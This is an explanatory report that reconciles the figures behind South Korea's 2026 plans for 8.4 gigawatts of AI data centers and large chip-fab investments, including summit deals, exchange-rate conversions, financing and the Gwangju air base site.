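# South Korea's plan for 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centers and €2.4 trillion of AI and chip investment

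## The June announcement, the San Francisco summit and the units used

On 29 June 2026 the South Korean government announced that three companies would build AI data centers with a combined capacity of 8.4 gigawatts by 2029. An AI data center is a building that houses processors for training and running AI models, with its own power and cooling equipment. Another 10 gigawatts are to follow by 2035, for a total of 18.4 gigawatts. In July the German newspaper Handelsblatt put planned Korean spending on chip plants, robots and AI data centers at about €2.4 trillion by 2035.

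A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Kepco (Korea Electric Power Corporation), the state-controlled utility that owns the grid, supplies South Korea's data centers. In 2024 the country's 161 data centers had contracts for a total of 2.5 GW, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increasing Number of Data Centers... Soaring Electricity Consumption*. The plan's first phase would add more than three times that amount.

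These are all targets, and private companies would have to meet most of them. President Lee Jae Myung acknowledged at the announcement that the investment decisions rested with the companies (Moon, 2026, *Lee vows to complete 'Korean-style AI industrial revolution' led by regions*). The "by 2029" date is also imprecise. A Reuters report carried by the radio station WDEZ gives the first half of 2028 as the latest date for starting construction, and the largest builder expects to open its sites in phases beginning in 2029.

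### The companies

SK Group, the country's second-largest conglomerate, is the largest builder and has taken on 5 of the 8.4 GW. The most relevant of its more than 175 affiliates are SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, and SK Telecom, a telephone company that is to build and run the data centers. GS Group, a conglomerate with businesses in energy, retail and construction, plans 2.4 GW. Naver, an internet company that runs the country's best-known search engine, plans the remaining 1 GW.

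Samsung Electronics is not on that list. Its role in the government's program is to make chips, which it already does on a scale that only a few companies can match. Chanlett-Avery and Lee wrote in a brief for the Asia Society that Samsung and SK Hynix together control roughly 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data, and current AI processors do not work without it. This near-duopoly explains why the heads of American AI companies meet with a Korean president.

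### The three megaprojects

The data centers are one of the government's three "megaprojects". The other two are semiconductors and "physical AI", the government's term for AI that controls robots, vehicles and factory machines. The chip project is the largest of the three in the June figures. Samsung and SK Hynix are to put 800 trillion won into four new memory fabs (chip factories) in Honam, in the southwest. SK, GS and Naver are to put 550 trillion won into the first phase of data centers. Theresia (2026) wrote in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, the presidential office's English account, that the companies had "collectively invested" this money, but it is planned spending for the years to 2029.

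The state promises electricity, water, land and quick permits for all three projects (The Korea Times, 2026), and Lee said that a dedicated aide in his office would oversee them. The government also wants the data centers to use Korean memory chips and to supply computing to robot makers in regions such as Saemangeum, on the southwestern coast, and Daegu, in the southeast. Officials hope the data centers will create a home market for Korean-designed AI processors, which have so far sold little compared with those of Nvidia, the American company whose processors are used in most AI data centers.

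The government has both a practical and a political reason for putting nearly all the new sites outside the Seoul region. The practical one is that the existing chip sites around Yongin and Pyeongtaek, south of the capital, "are already approaching their limits" in power and water, Lee said in his June speech. Honam has cheap land, water and plenty of renewable electricity. Data centers are also now clustered around Seoul, where they compete for power from the same crowded grid.

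The older, political reason is regional imbalance. About half of all South Koreans live in the capital region, and Lee's government has a strategy, "5-Pole 3-Special", to reorganize the country into five large regions and three self-governing provinces. Three weeks before the announcement, *Major investment projects set for imminent unveiling* (Bae, 2026) tied the investment projects to that strategy. At a meeting with mayors and governors on 26 August, Lee called severe regional imbalance the starting point of "virtually all the major problems" of the country, according to Financial News' *The Root Cause of South Korea's Major Problems Is Severe Regional Imbalance* (2026). The Korea Times' *Lee says balanced regional development critical to Korea's survival, growth* (2026) discussed the megaprojects in the same context.

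Critics accused the government of pressuring companies to build factories in regions it favors. Lee replied that the state must not push losses onto companies, and that public infrastructure and tax incentives would let them "judge this region to be far more advantageous". *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026) reports that the incentives for data centers include a special electricity tariff, a public list of high-voltage substations with spare capacity, and faster grid assessments for sites outside the capital region. Lee's reply partly concedes the critics' point, since companies would hardly need such help if the provinces were already the obvious place to build. But SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said that his group's first 5 GW would go where it had already secured power and land. If that is right, the sites the government favors may be close to those that suit the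 company, at least in the first phase.

### From the June briefing to the July summit

Lee presented the three megaprojects on 29 June at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul, with the chairmen of Samsung and SK beside him. On 2 July he told officials to put the necessary laws and budgets at the top of the national agenda, according to Financial News' *Mega Projects Are Not a Favor to the Regions* (2026). On 5 July SK Telecom published its own long-term plan, for up to 15 GW by 2035. By 14 July the government had set up a task force of several ministries to deal with sites, power, water and financing, according to Kim (2026), in *Government Task Force Launched to Support AI Data Center Mega-Projects*.

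Lee hosted an AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July, at the start of a tour of the Americas. About 230 people attended. Nguyen (2026), in *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*, listed among them Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hock Tan of the chip designer Broadcom, and the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver. In his speech Lee recalled the June plan and, in the next paragraph, announced "a major AI investment initiative" by Korean and foreign companies. His policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, said the visit was meant to present the megaprojects as a joint undertaking with the big American technology companies. These statements probably explain why newspapers reported the old target together with the new deals. Han (2026), in *Let's Seize the 3- to 5-Year 'Golden Window'*, reported that the target was still 18.4 GW when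 the government and industry launched an "AI Data Center Alliance" on 29 July. The Ministry of Finance and Economy's *Current Economic Situation, November 2026* (2026) still listed the three megaprojects first among the ministry's growth policies.

### What the $950 billion of San Francisco deals were

The largest figure from the summit, $950 billion, is mostly what foreign customers would pay Korean companies for chips, not money to build the data centers. SK has agreements worth $750 billion to supply Nvidia and other technology companies over five years. More than $500 billion of that comes from a partnership between SK Hynix and Nvidia, according to *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026). The rest is a memorandum of understanding between Samsung and Broadcom, worth up to $200 billion through 2030. It covers memory chips, foundry work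 (making chips to another company's design) and advanced packaging, which joins several finished chips into one unit.

Kim Yong-beom described these deals as advance orders, meaning that the customers will buy the chips if the Korean companies make them. "This is not an investment," he told reporters, according to The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee's three flagship megaprojects into global investment*. The deals total 1,375 trillion won. This happens to be almost the same as the 1,350 trillion won that companies are to spend on the southwestern fabs and the first data centers, which makes the two easier to confuse.

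Kim called the orders "advance contracts", but NVIDIA (2026) announced that it and SK had signed letters of intent, and Samsung has a memorandum. Such documents usually leave quantities and prices to later contracts. The scarcity of memory is some reason to expect those contracts to follow. Chey said that he would not be surprised if Huang soon asked for more, according to DealStreetAsia's *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950b deals*.

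The $950 billion covers more than chips. Nvidia described its $500-billion-plus plan with SK as covering both memory supply and an SK Telecom data center of up to 2 GW, and did not say how the sum was split between them. Kim, however, counted all of SK's $750 billion as memory. If part of the sum is for the data center, that money would probably go from SK to Nvidia rather than from Nvidia to SK, since SK Telecom would fill the building with Nvidia's systems. Kim counted the summit's other data center agreements, for about 5 GW in all, separately from the chip deals.

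Chip sales could still help pay for the buildings, though only indirectly. SK Hynix's profits strengthen the group that SK Telecom belongs to, but SK Hynix also plans to spend 400 trillion won on its own new base in the southwest. Tax revenue could help too. A senior official said on 5 July that the government would put windfall tax revenue from the chip boom into a fund to help finance major industrial projects (Connor, 2026, *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom*). Both sources of money depend on chip prices staying high for years.

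### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and won

A gigawatt measures the rate at which a site can use electricity. The total it uses over time is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. A data center's capacity is the most power it can draw, so its actual use over a year is lower whenever some of the machines are idle or doing lighter work.

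Developers measure data centers in gigawatts because electricity is usually the hardest thing to get and limits everything else in the building. A grid connection also outlasts the processors, which owners replace every few years. SK Telecom expects to spend about 70 trillion won per gigawatt, most of it on computing equipment rather than construction, judging from the company's explanation in The Korea Times' *SK Telecom plans 15GW AI data center buildout across Korea by 2035*. At the summit, Kim spoke of about 5 GW and roughly 2 million graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. That works out to 2.5 kilowatts per processor, including its share of memory, networking and cooling, which is about the draw of an electric kettle.

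Gigawatts are a poor measure of computing, however. Newer processors do more work with the same electricity, so two sites with the same power capacity can differ greatly in output. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that each gigawatt would produce "up to 400 trillion tokens" (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). He did not say over what period, so the figure does not show how fast the data centers would produce tokens.

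The government's announcement also did not specify whether 8.4 GW is the power for whole sites or for their computers alone. Computers use most of a site's electricity, but cooling, power conversion and lighting need some too. Engineers call the ratio of a site's total power to its computers' power its power usage effectiveness. If that ratio is 1.25, 8.4 GW for whole sites would leave about 6.7 GW for the computers, while 8.4 GW for the computers alone would require 10.5 GW from the grid. The extra 2.1 GW is about the output of two large reactors. The climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, promised the data centers "at least 8 GW" of power, which fits whole sites better but is too imprecise to confirm that reading.

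Listed data center capacity may never be built. According to The Asia Business Daily, a 2023 survey by the trade and industry ministry pointed to 49 GW of demand from new data centers by 2029. A year later, contracts for all the country's data centers totaled only 2.5 GW.

The sums of money are also easy to misread. A trillion won is 10^12 won, and some English-language reports call 1,000 trillion won a quadrillion, as *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026) does for the data center total. Dollar figures depend on the exchange rate each newsroom uses. *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (Kim, 2026) and The Korea Times reported the same 800 trillion won of chip plants on the same day, but The Korea Times gave the sum as $585 billion. The two official totals for the program also differ, and exchange rates cannot explain that gap because both totals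 are in won. The presidential office gave 1,558 trillion won in June, and less than four weeks later Lee gave about 4,700 trillion won in his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*.

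## What the €2.4 trillion figure adds together

Handelsblatt's breakdown of the €2.4 trillion is not available, so it is unclear which companies and projects the newspaper counted. According to figures the Korean government and companies published in June, the government's program is worth 1,558 trillion won (about €890 billion), while Samsung and SK together have pledged 4,755 trillion won (about €2.7 trillion). Most of the €2.4 trillion must therefore come from the two groups' long-term plans, and most of that money is for chips.

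The same plans probably explain why the total Lee gave in July, about 4,700 trillion won, was three times the June figure. The July total is very close to everything Samsung and SK say they will invest in the country, including chip sites they were already building.

### The government's 1,558 trillion won

The 800 trillion won for the Honam fabs and the 550 trillion for the first phase of data centers make up most of the official total. Caixin Global's *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push* (2026) adds about 81 trillion won that Samsung and SK Hynix are to spend on packaging high-bandwidth memory in the central Chungcheong region. These three items come to 1,431 trillion won, which leaves 127 trillion, or 8% of the total, without a published explanation.

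The missing money is most likely for physical AI, the only one of the three megaprojects without a published sum. Caixin Global lists the project's main parts, including a robot plant that Hyundai Motor is to build in Saemangeum, but gives no price for them. Some of the 127 trillion won may be public money for chips. Yang says the government plans to put 30 trillion won into the chip industry over 15 years. If the official total includes that, about 97 trillion won is left for robots and anything else.

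The 1,558 trillion won also leaves out the second phase of data centers. The science minister expects data center spending to exceed 1,000 trillion won by around 2035, according to the Reuters report on WDEZ. Counting both phases would raise the government's total to at least 2,000 trillion won.

### What Samsung and SK pledged

SK's pledge, the simpler of the two company pledges, totals 2,100 trillion won. SK Hynix plans to spend 1,100 trillion won on chips, and the group plans to spend 1,000 trillion on 15 GW of data centers by 2035. Argus' *S Korea's Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026) breaks down the chip money into 600 trillion won for Yongin, 100 trillion for Cheongju in the center of the country, and 400 trillion for the southwest.

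Samsung's 2,655 trillion won covers the whole group and much more than AI. NSP News' *Samsung, To Invest KRW 2,655 Trillion in Future Industries in Korea* (2026) reports that 2,030 trillion of it is for chip clusters such as Pyeongtaek and Yongin. The other 625 trillion goes to three regions: 425 trillion to Honam, 140 trillion to Chungcheong and 60 trillion to Yeongnam, in the southeast. The regional money is for chip plants and two data centers, as well as smartphone displays, batteries, solar power and a shipbuilding hub.

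Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a notice to investors, lists about 2,450 trillion won of this for Samsung Electronics, the group's largest company, including about 2,100 trillion for semiconductors. Chips therefore make up about two-thirds of the combined 4,755 trillion won, and SK's data centers about a fifth. The rest is for Samsung's other businesses.

Another common total, 3,755 trillion won, is the sum of Samsung's 2,655 trillion and SK Hynix's 1,100 trillion. It includes Samsung's batteries and ships and excludes all of SK's data centers, although Argus called it "chip plans".

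Neither group has committed to the full amount. In its notice, Samsung Electronics called the plan "a guideline for reference" that may change with the market, and gave no date for a board decision. *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won* (Song, 2026) reports that SK Hynix will invest in phases as market conditions allow. According to The Investor, SK Hynix's board approved about 54 trillion won in August for one fab in Yongin and one in Cheongju. This is the firmest part of the plan so far, and it makes up 5% of the company's 1,100 trillion won.

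### Money that appears in both totals

The government's total and the companies' totals overlap heavily, so adding them would count the same buildings twice. The 800 trillion won for the Honam fabs is Samsung's 400 trillion for the city of Gwangju plus SK Hynix's 400 trillion for the southwest. SK's first 5 GW of data centers is included in both the government's 550 trillion and SK's own 1,000 trillion. The packaging money also comes from Samsung and SK Hynix, so it is presumably part of their pledges.

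Adding 1,558 trillion to 4,755 trillion gives 6,313 trillion won, of which about 1,200 trillion would be double counting. The double-counting estimate assumes that SK's share of the first-phase data center money matches its share of the capacity.

The government's program includes some money that Samsung and SK did not pledge. GS and Naver are to build 3.4 GW of the first phase, which would cost about 220 trillion won at that phase's average cost per gigawatt. Some of the unexplained 127 trillion won may come from other companies or the state. Without double counting, the combined total would therefore be between about 4,980 trillion and 5,100 trillion won.

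Other Korean companies have promised investment on top of the Samsung and SK totals. In November 2025, Hyundai Motor pledged 125.2 trillion won and LG pledged 100 trillion won, according to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網.

### How exchange rates change the totals

On the day of the announcement, APA's *Südkorea will Milliarden in Chips und KI stecken* (2026) converted 1,000 trillion won to €569 billion. At that rate, €2.4 trillion is about 4,220 trillion won.

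The won then rose against the dollar. Kim's Associated Press report of 29 June used a rate of about 1,544 won to the dollar. *국내 기업·글로벌 빅테크, 9500억달러 AI 반도체 협력 추진한다* (유, 2026) used about 1,464 won on 25 July. If the euro held steady against the dollar over those weeks, €2.4 trillion had fallen to about 4,000 trillion won by late July. The table's July column also assumes a steady euro.

| Total in won | In euros, 29 June | In euros, late July (estimate) |
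|---|---|---|
| 1,558 trillion (government program) | €0.89 trillion | €0.94 trillion |
| 3,755 trillion (Samsung and SK Hynix) | €2.14 trillion | €2.25 trillion |
| 4,755 trillion (Samsung and all of SK) | €2.71 trillion | €2.85 trillion |

None of these totals equals €2.4 trillion at either exchange rate. Handelsblatt must have counted a different set of projects or years, or used another rate.

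Dollar figures vary even more. Argus gave the 3,755 trillion won as $2.3 trillion, which implies about 1,640 won to the dollar. A day later, ServerNews' *Южная Корея инвестирует почти $3 трлн в полупроводники и ИИ* (2026) gave it as $2.74 trillion, which implies about 1,370. At the Associated Press rate, the sum is $2.43 trillion. The $440 billion gap between the Argus and ServerNews figures exceeds the cost of the entire first phase of data centers, about $356 billion.

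ServerNews also used two exchange rates in one article, converting Samsung's 2,655 trillion won to $1.7 trillion and the 2,030 trillion won for chip clusters to $1.48 trillion. It then gave the remaining 625 trillion won as $0.22 trillion, apparently by subtracting one dollar figure from the other. The correct figure is about $0.4 trillion.

### The other headline totals

Most of the remaining differences between headlines come from what each report counted. *Samsung, SK prep record spending to sustain South Korea's AI lead* (Lee and Choi) counted only the Honam fabs and the first data centers, and The Next Web (2026) used the same total. *Samsung, SK reportedly to invest $1.3 trillion over 10 years* (Kang and Kim, 2026) relayed a press report about Samsung and SK alone shortly before the announcement. *SK Group announces US$ 1.36 trillion investment into South Korean expansion* (W.Media,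 2026) covered only SK.

Three other reports gave totals without listing all the parts, so what each total includes has to be inferred from the amounts. They are Reuters' *SK Hynix to spend $64 billion on memory chip plants* (2026), Yoo's *South Korea's trillion-dollar AI bet raises questions over politics, not technology* (2026), and The Standard's *The half trillion dollar bet*. For these three, the table uses exchange rates from around the date of the announcement.

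| Headline total | Source | In won | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $576 billion | The Standard | about 890 trillion | Probably the Honam fabs and the packaging plants (881 trillion) |
| $880 billion | Lee and Choi | 1,350 trillion | Honam fabs and first-phase data centers |
| $974 billion | Yoo | about 1,510 trillion | Probably most or all of the government's program |
| $1.3 trillion | Kang and Kim | up to 2,000 trillion | Samsung and SK over ten years, as reported before the announcement |
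| $1.36 trillion | W.Media | 2,100 trillion | SK's chips and data centers |
| $2.1 trillion | Reuters | about 3,260 trillion | Probably the chip spending of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix (3,200 trillion) |
| $2.3 trillion | Argus | 3,755 trillion | All of Samsung's pledge, and SK Hynix |
| $2.74 trillion | ServerNews | 3,755 trillion | The same |

### Older plans and spending after 2035

SK had announced a large part of the money before June. It raised its plan for Yongin to 600 trillion won in November 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Cluster Investment to Expand to 600 Trillion Won*. The June announcement kept that amount but brought the schedule forward. SK Hynix now aims to complete the cluster in 2033 instead of 2045, according to Song.

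In November 2025, Samsung also pledged 450 trillion won over five years. The projects included a fifth production line at Pyeongtaek, a data center in South Jeolla and a base for making solid-state batteries, according to 鉅亨網. Samsung's June plan covers the Pyeongtaek site, a data center in the same province and solid-state batteries, so it very likely includes the earlier pledge.

The government had also set out a plan for a chip cluster in December 2025, which Financial News' *Leap to Become World's No. 2 in Semiconductors* (2025) put at about 700 trillion won by 2047. The Honam fabs and most of the data centers are the largest items in the June program that do not appear in these earlier pledges.

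Samsung's plan also runs well past 2035. Samsung Electronics, which accounts for more than 90% of the group's 2,655 trillion won, gave an end date of 31 December 2040, although ServerNews described the total as spending over the next decade. If the group spends evenly over the 15 years from 2026, about 885 trillion won will come after 2035. Samsung and SK together would then spend about 3,870 trillion won by 2035 if SK completes its plan by then. SK Hynix may take longer because it has tied the pace of its southwestern project to demand.

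### Company money and public money

Companies are to provide nearly all of the money, although Theresia described the program as "public-private investment". They are to pay for all of the fabs, packaging plants and data centers, which make up 92% of the government's total. Even if the state paid for the entire unexplained remainder, its share would be 8%.

The only specific public sum is the 30 trillion won for the chip industry, which comes to 2 trillion won a year over 15 years. Samsung Electronics spent about that much every two weeks in 2025, when its capital expenditure was 52.7 trillion won, according to its *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026). The planned fund from windfall chip taxes could add more, although Connor reported that the government also wants it to support younger generations. The state may contribute more than these sums suggest, because the published breakdown has no figures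 for the tax incentives or for the promised power and water supply.

### Compared with the Korean economy

South Korea's GDP was roughly 2,550 trillion won in 2024. The government's program equals about 60% of that, and the combined pledges of Samsung and SK equal almost two years of GDP. The companies would spread the spending over 10 to 15 years, so the burden is smaller than these comparisons suggest.

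If Samsung and SK spread their spending evenly, they would invest about 390 trillion won a year until 2035, or 15% of South Korea's 2024 GDP. All fixed investment in the country, including homes, roads and machinery, usually comes to about 30% of GDP. The two groups' spending would equal about half of that, and a larger share of business investment alone. These percentages would fall as the economy grows. Much of the data center money would pay for imported processors, so it would add less to Korean output than its size suggests.

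Not all of this would be extra investment, because the pledges include what the companies would spend anyway. If Samsung Electronics repeated its 2025 capital expenditure every year until 2040, it would spend about 790 trillion won, nearly a third of the 2,450 trillion it has pledged. It plans to spend a record of more than 110 trillion won on facilities and research in 2026, according to Financial News' *Chairman Lee Jae-yong Bets on Record 110 Trillion Won Investment* (2026). Fifteen years at that level would come to 1,650 trillion won, or two-thirds of the pledge if the pledge includes research. Samsung has not specified whether it does.

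## The chip plants and robot factories

Construction of the chip plants is furthest along where Samsung and SK Hynix already operate. The four fabs planned for Honam are much further behind. At the end of November 2026, an air base still occupied the site, and the companies had not signed contracts to move in.

| Site | Company | Planned spending (won) | Plan | State at the end of November 2026 |
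|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwangju (Honam) | Samsung, SK Hynix | 800 trillion | Four memory fabs | Site chosen, power supply agreements signed |
| Pyeongtaek | Samsung | No separate figure | Fifth production line, P5 | Under construction |
| Yongin | Samsung | 360 trillion | Six fabs by 2040 | Site in development |
| Yongin | SK Hynix | 600 trillion | Four fabs by 2033 | First fab to start up in 2027 |
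| Cheongju | SK Hynix | 100 trillion | Memory fab and packaging | New plants preparing to start work |
| Onyang and Cheonan | Samsung | 60 trillion | HBM packaging | Work began at Onyang in September |
| Saemangeum | Hyundai Motor | 9 trillion | Robots, data center, hydrogen, solar power | Robot plant to start in 2028 |

### The existing chip regions

Samsung will build the phases of P5 at Pyeongtaek at the same time instead of one after another, and expects to finish three to four years early, according to Caixin Global. Its six fabs at Yongin are to be complete in 2040, seven years ahead of the old schedule. *반도체는 전력만 있으면 끝?* (권, 2026) puts their cost at 360 trillion won, or 60 trillion per fab. SK Hynix's four Yongin fabs cost 150 trillion won each, and the Honam fabs 200 trillion each. The Samsung figure probably dates from an older plan or leaves out much of the equipment, since the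 company now expects to invest 2,030 trillion won in its chip clusters.

At Cheongju, SK Hynix plans to spend 80 trillion won on a fab called M17 for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and 20 trillion won on packaging. The city already has much of the land, power and water the new plants need. President Lee said on 12 November that preparations to start work there were on schedule (문, 2026, *李 "메가프로젝트, 지역·국민 삶 바꾸는 '모두의 성장'으로 완성*).

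Cheongju is also part of the 81 trillion won packaging base in the Chungcheong region. In June, Reuters put Samsung's share at 56 trillion won, which leaves 25 trillion for SK Hynix. Samsung has since raised its figure to 60 trillion, including 46 trillion for its Onyang campus in the city of Asan.

Onyang was the first of the megaprojects to reach construction. Asan's officials handled the factory approval and the building permit in parallel and finished in three months instead of the usual ten (정, 2026, *삼성 113조 아산 투자 첫발…온양에 HBM 패키징 5라인*). Samsung started work in September and plans to open the plant in June 2028, a year early. The site was easy to start on because Samsung already owned and operated the campus.

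### Why memory makers are expanding now

Memory is scarce and extremely profitable. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above its 2025 average, and its memory lines ran at 100% of capacity, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026). According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK Hynix's managers told analysts in October that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply, and that its output of DRAM, the working memory of computers, was in effect sold out through 2029. HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, so it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factory space.

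SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate demand, but customers have signed long contracts and paid deposits, which supports the forecast. Korean officials also worry about market share. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, argued in June that the country had to add capacity early or lose customers to rivals such as the American company Micron.

Memory makers risk opening their new fabs at the same time and creating a glut. They have often expanded during shortages and then suffered when prices collapsed. SK Hynix's managers answered that more fabs would not increase supply proportionally, because advanced chips take more production steps. That is plausible for HBM, but the company would still be vulnerable if AI spending fell.

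### What doubling DRAM output involves

The government wants South Korea to double its DRAM production capacity within five years, according to Yang. Caixin Global described the goal more narrowly, as doubling memory capacity in the capital region. Either way, nearly all of the increase would have to come from existing sites, because the first Honam fab is not due to start production until June 2030.

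Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year. Manufacturers can process more silicon wafers, the discs on which they make chips, but this requires new dust-free production halls, called clean rooms. They can also fit more memory onto each wafer by making the circuits finer, though SK Hynix says the gains from this are shrinking. The company is therefore doing both, moving to a newer DRAM process while bringing its M15X plant in Cheongju to full capacity by the end of 2026 and preparing its first Yongin fab.

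Even doubling capacity might not end the shortage. SK Hynix expects the DRAM demand that the industry can meet to grow by around 25% in 2027. Five years of growth at that rate would triple it. The comparison is rough because the government did not say whether it measures capacity in wafers or in the amount of memory they hold.

### How a fab is built in stages

Building a fab starts with leveling the ground and connecting power and water. Builders then put up the shell and fit out the clean rooms, often one section at a time. The chipmaker installs machines in the first section, runs test wafers and begins selling chips while work continues on the rest.

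Most of the money goes into equipment. At Onyang, Samsung plans to spend 6 trillion won on the building and then 40 trillion on equipment in stages, according to 박 (2026), in *이재용 "온양, 최첨단 HBM 거점으로"…공장 가동 1년 앞당긴다*. Some of the 40 trillion is for older lines on the campus. If the Honam fabs had the same split, their buildings would cost about 100 trillion of the 800 trillion won. The real share could differ because Onyang packages chips rather than making them, but the companies could still open a fab and postpone most of the spending.

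SK Hynix's 400 trillion won for Honam includes production equipment, and the company said it would proceed "according to market demand and board approvals", Reuters reported. The board can therefore approve one building, wait for orders and then decide on the next set of machines. The two fabs it approved in August are in Yongin and Cheongju, outside Honam.

### How the companies pay for fabs

Both companies can currently pay for their fabs out of profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, 106.5 trillion of it from chips (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026). SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80% (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026).

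These profits far exceed the yearly spending the plans require. Samsung Electronics plans to spend 2,100 trillion won on semiconductors through 2040, or 140 trillion a year. SK Hynix plans to spend 1,100 trillion, or 110 trillion a year if spread over ten years. At the third-quarter rate, Samsung's chip business would earn about 425 trillion won a year and SK Hynix about 333 trillion.

Neither company could comfortably finance its plan at 2025 prices. The reported growth rates imply that Samsung as a whole made an operating profit of about 12 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025 and SK Hynix about 11 trillion, or under 50 trillion a year each. Operating profit is only a rough guide to available cash, because it is measured before tax and after depreciation.

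Samsung is also spending only about half the planned average of 140 trillion won a year. It invested 52.8 trillion won in chip facilities from January to September 2026, an annual pace of about 70 trillion.

Long-term contracts make the income more predictable. SK Hynix has signed them with 14 large customers, including cloud companies, and they cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts usually last five years. They keep the price within a set range, and customers pay deposits, which they can lose if they do not buy. Samsung plans to put 60% to 70% of its DRAM and flash capacity under such contracts, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다*.

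However, the contracts offer little security for Honam, because a five-year contract signed in 2026 ends in 2031, about a year after the first Honam fab is due to start. SK Hynix is discussing longer terms with some customers, but the existing contracts mainly support Yongin and Cheongju.

Companies can also raise money for fabs by issuing shares or bonds, but SK Hynix evidently does not consider itself short of money for the fabs it has approved. It cut its borrowings by 2.8 trillion won in the third quarter and held 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt at the end of September, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. It plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, mostly by buying back shares, and intends to spend the same amount at Cheongju. If memory prices fell, it might need to raise money from investors when its shares were worth less.

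The government's 30 trillion won over 15 years matters much less. The money is for the whole chip industry, from design to packaging, so smaller companies may benefit more. For Samsung and SK Hynix, the state's main contribution is a site with power and water.

### Turning an air base into a chip cluster

On 6 July, the government chose Gwangju Airport, which is also an air force base, as the site. It has 8.3 square kilometers of level, state-owned land near the city and a high-speed rail station. Kang said the companies considered it the best of the southwestern candidates, according to *Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub* (Lee, 2026). Local media expect Samsung to take the southern half and SK Hynix the northern half.

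On 10 August President Lee told the defense ministry to move the base's functions elsewhere by mid-2028. *광주 군공항 이전·반도체 산단 병행 추진…2029년 팹 1차 완공* (장, 2026) reported that builders would start on the ammunition depot's land, which is to become available first. The city wants to offer about a quarter of the site early, begin groundwork in 2027 and have initial power and water by the end of 2028. Production is to start in June 2030, according to *SK는 부지·삼성은 속도 각기 다른 전략… 호남 반도체 투자 구체화* (이, 2026).

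Lee's term also ends in June 2030, and Kang has said that the government wants the fabs finished before then. He pointed to Kumamoto in Japan, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built a fab in about two years. But according to Kim, SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said that SK Hynix had needed nine years to establish its large cluster in Gyeonggi Province, around Seoul.

The air base makes the schedule harder to keep. The air force plans to spread its aircraft and other functions among bases such as Yecheon, Seosan and Chungju until a new base opens at Muan, which the government expects at the end of 2032. American forces also use the Gwangju base. The areas they use, alone or shared, cover about 1.7 square kilometers, or a fifth of the site, and South Korea must negotiate their return. Yoon Young-dae, who advises the city of Daegu on moving military facilities, said that cleaning the soil at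 other returned bases took at least four to five years (권, 2026, *삼성·SK 호남 반도체…광주 군공항 '이전비용·한미협의·작전공백' 변수*).

If Gwangju's American areas needed the same treatment after mid-2028, they would be ready in 2032 or 2033. The first fab can open in 2030 only if its land lies outside those areas or needs little cleaning. Later fabs could wait longer, which may suit companies that want to see how demand develops.

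Samsung and SK Hynix executives inspected the base in July, and both companies signed power supply agreements with Kepco in August. SK Hynix has asked for as much land as possible, and a senior Samsung executive said that preparations for Honam would begin much earlier than planned. The city had hoped to sign an entry agreement with SK Hynix in October, but at the end of November it was still expected "in the coming weeks", now together with Samsung's, according to Nam (2026) in *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure*.

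The entry agreements will divide the land but will not be binding, and officials do not expect them to include construction schedules. Nam suggested that the companies would find it hard to withdraw after signing with the land ministry and a state-run land corporation. A public withdrawal would probably be hard, but a delay would be much easier because the agreements would not set deadlines.

In November the US Trade Representative cited the Honam project in a report as an example of Korean policy that creates too much chip capacity, "untethered to market conditions". The report was issued under Section 301, which lets Washington impose tariffs over unfair trade practices. The complaint is strange during a shortage, when American companies are asking for more memory. Korean industry officials suspect that Washington wants grounds for tariffs or more Korean fabs in the United States. Tariffs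 or new American fabs could leave less money for Honam.

### The dispute over Honam

Opposition politicians say that politics determined the location. Jang Dong-hyeok, leader of the conservative People Power Party, called the decision "arm-twisting". Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, warned that if politicians choose the site of a strategic industry first, the country could lose both regional balance and competitiveness, according to *Seoul Bets Big*, a briefing by the law firm Foley. Honam has long voted for Lee's Democratic Party, so critics suspect that the government was rewarding its supporters.

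Kang replied that the investment came from rising demand for chips, not from government pressure. Demand explains why the companies want more fabs, but not why they want them in Honam. Their preference for the airport doesn't explain this either, since Kang was comparing it only with other sites in the southwest. On 10 June, Samsung was studying a packaging plant in Gwangju, according to *Samsung mulls new chip packaging plant in Gwangju* (Nam, 2026). Nineteen days later, it announced two fabs there for 400 trillion won. The companies may have discussed fabs privately for much longer, but the public timeline fits the critics' account better than Kang's.

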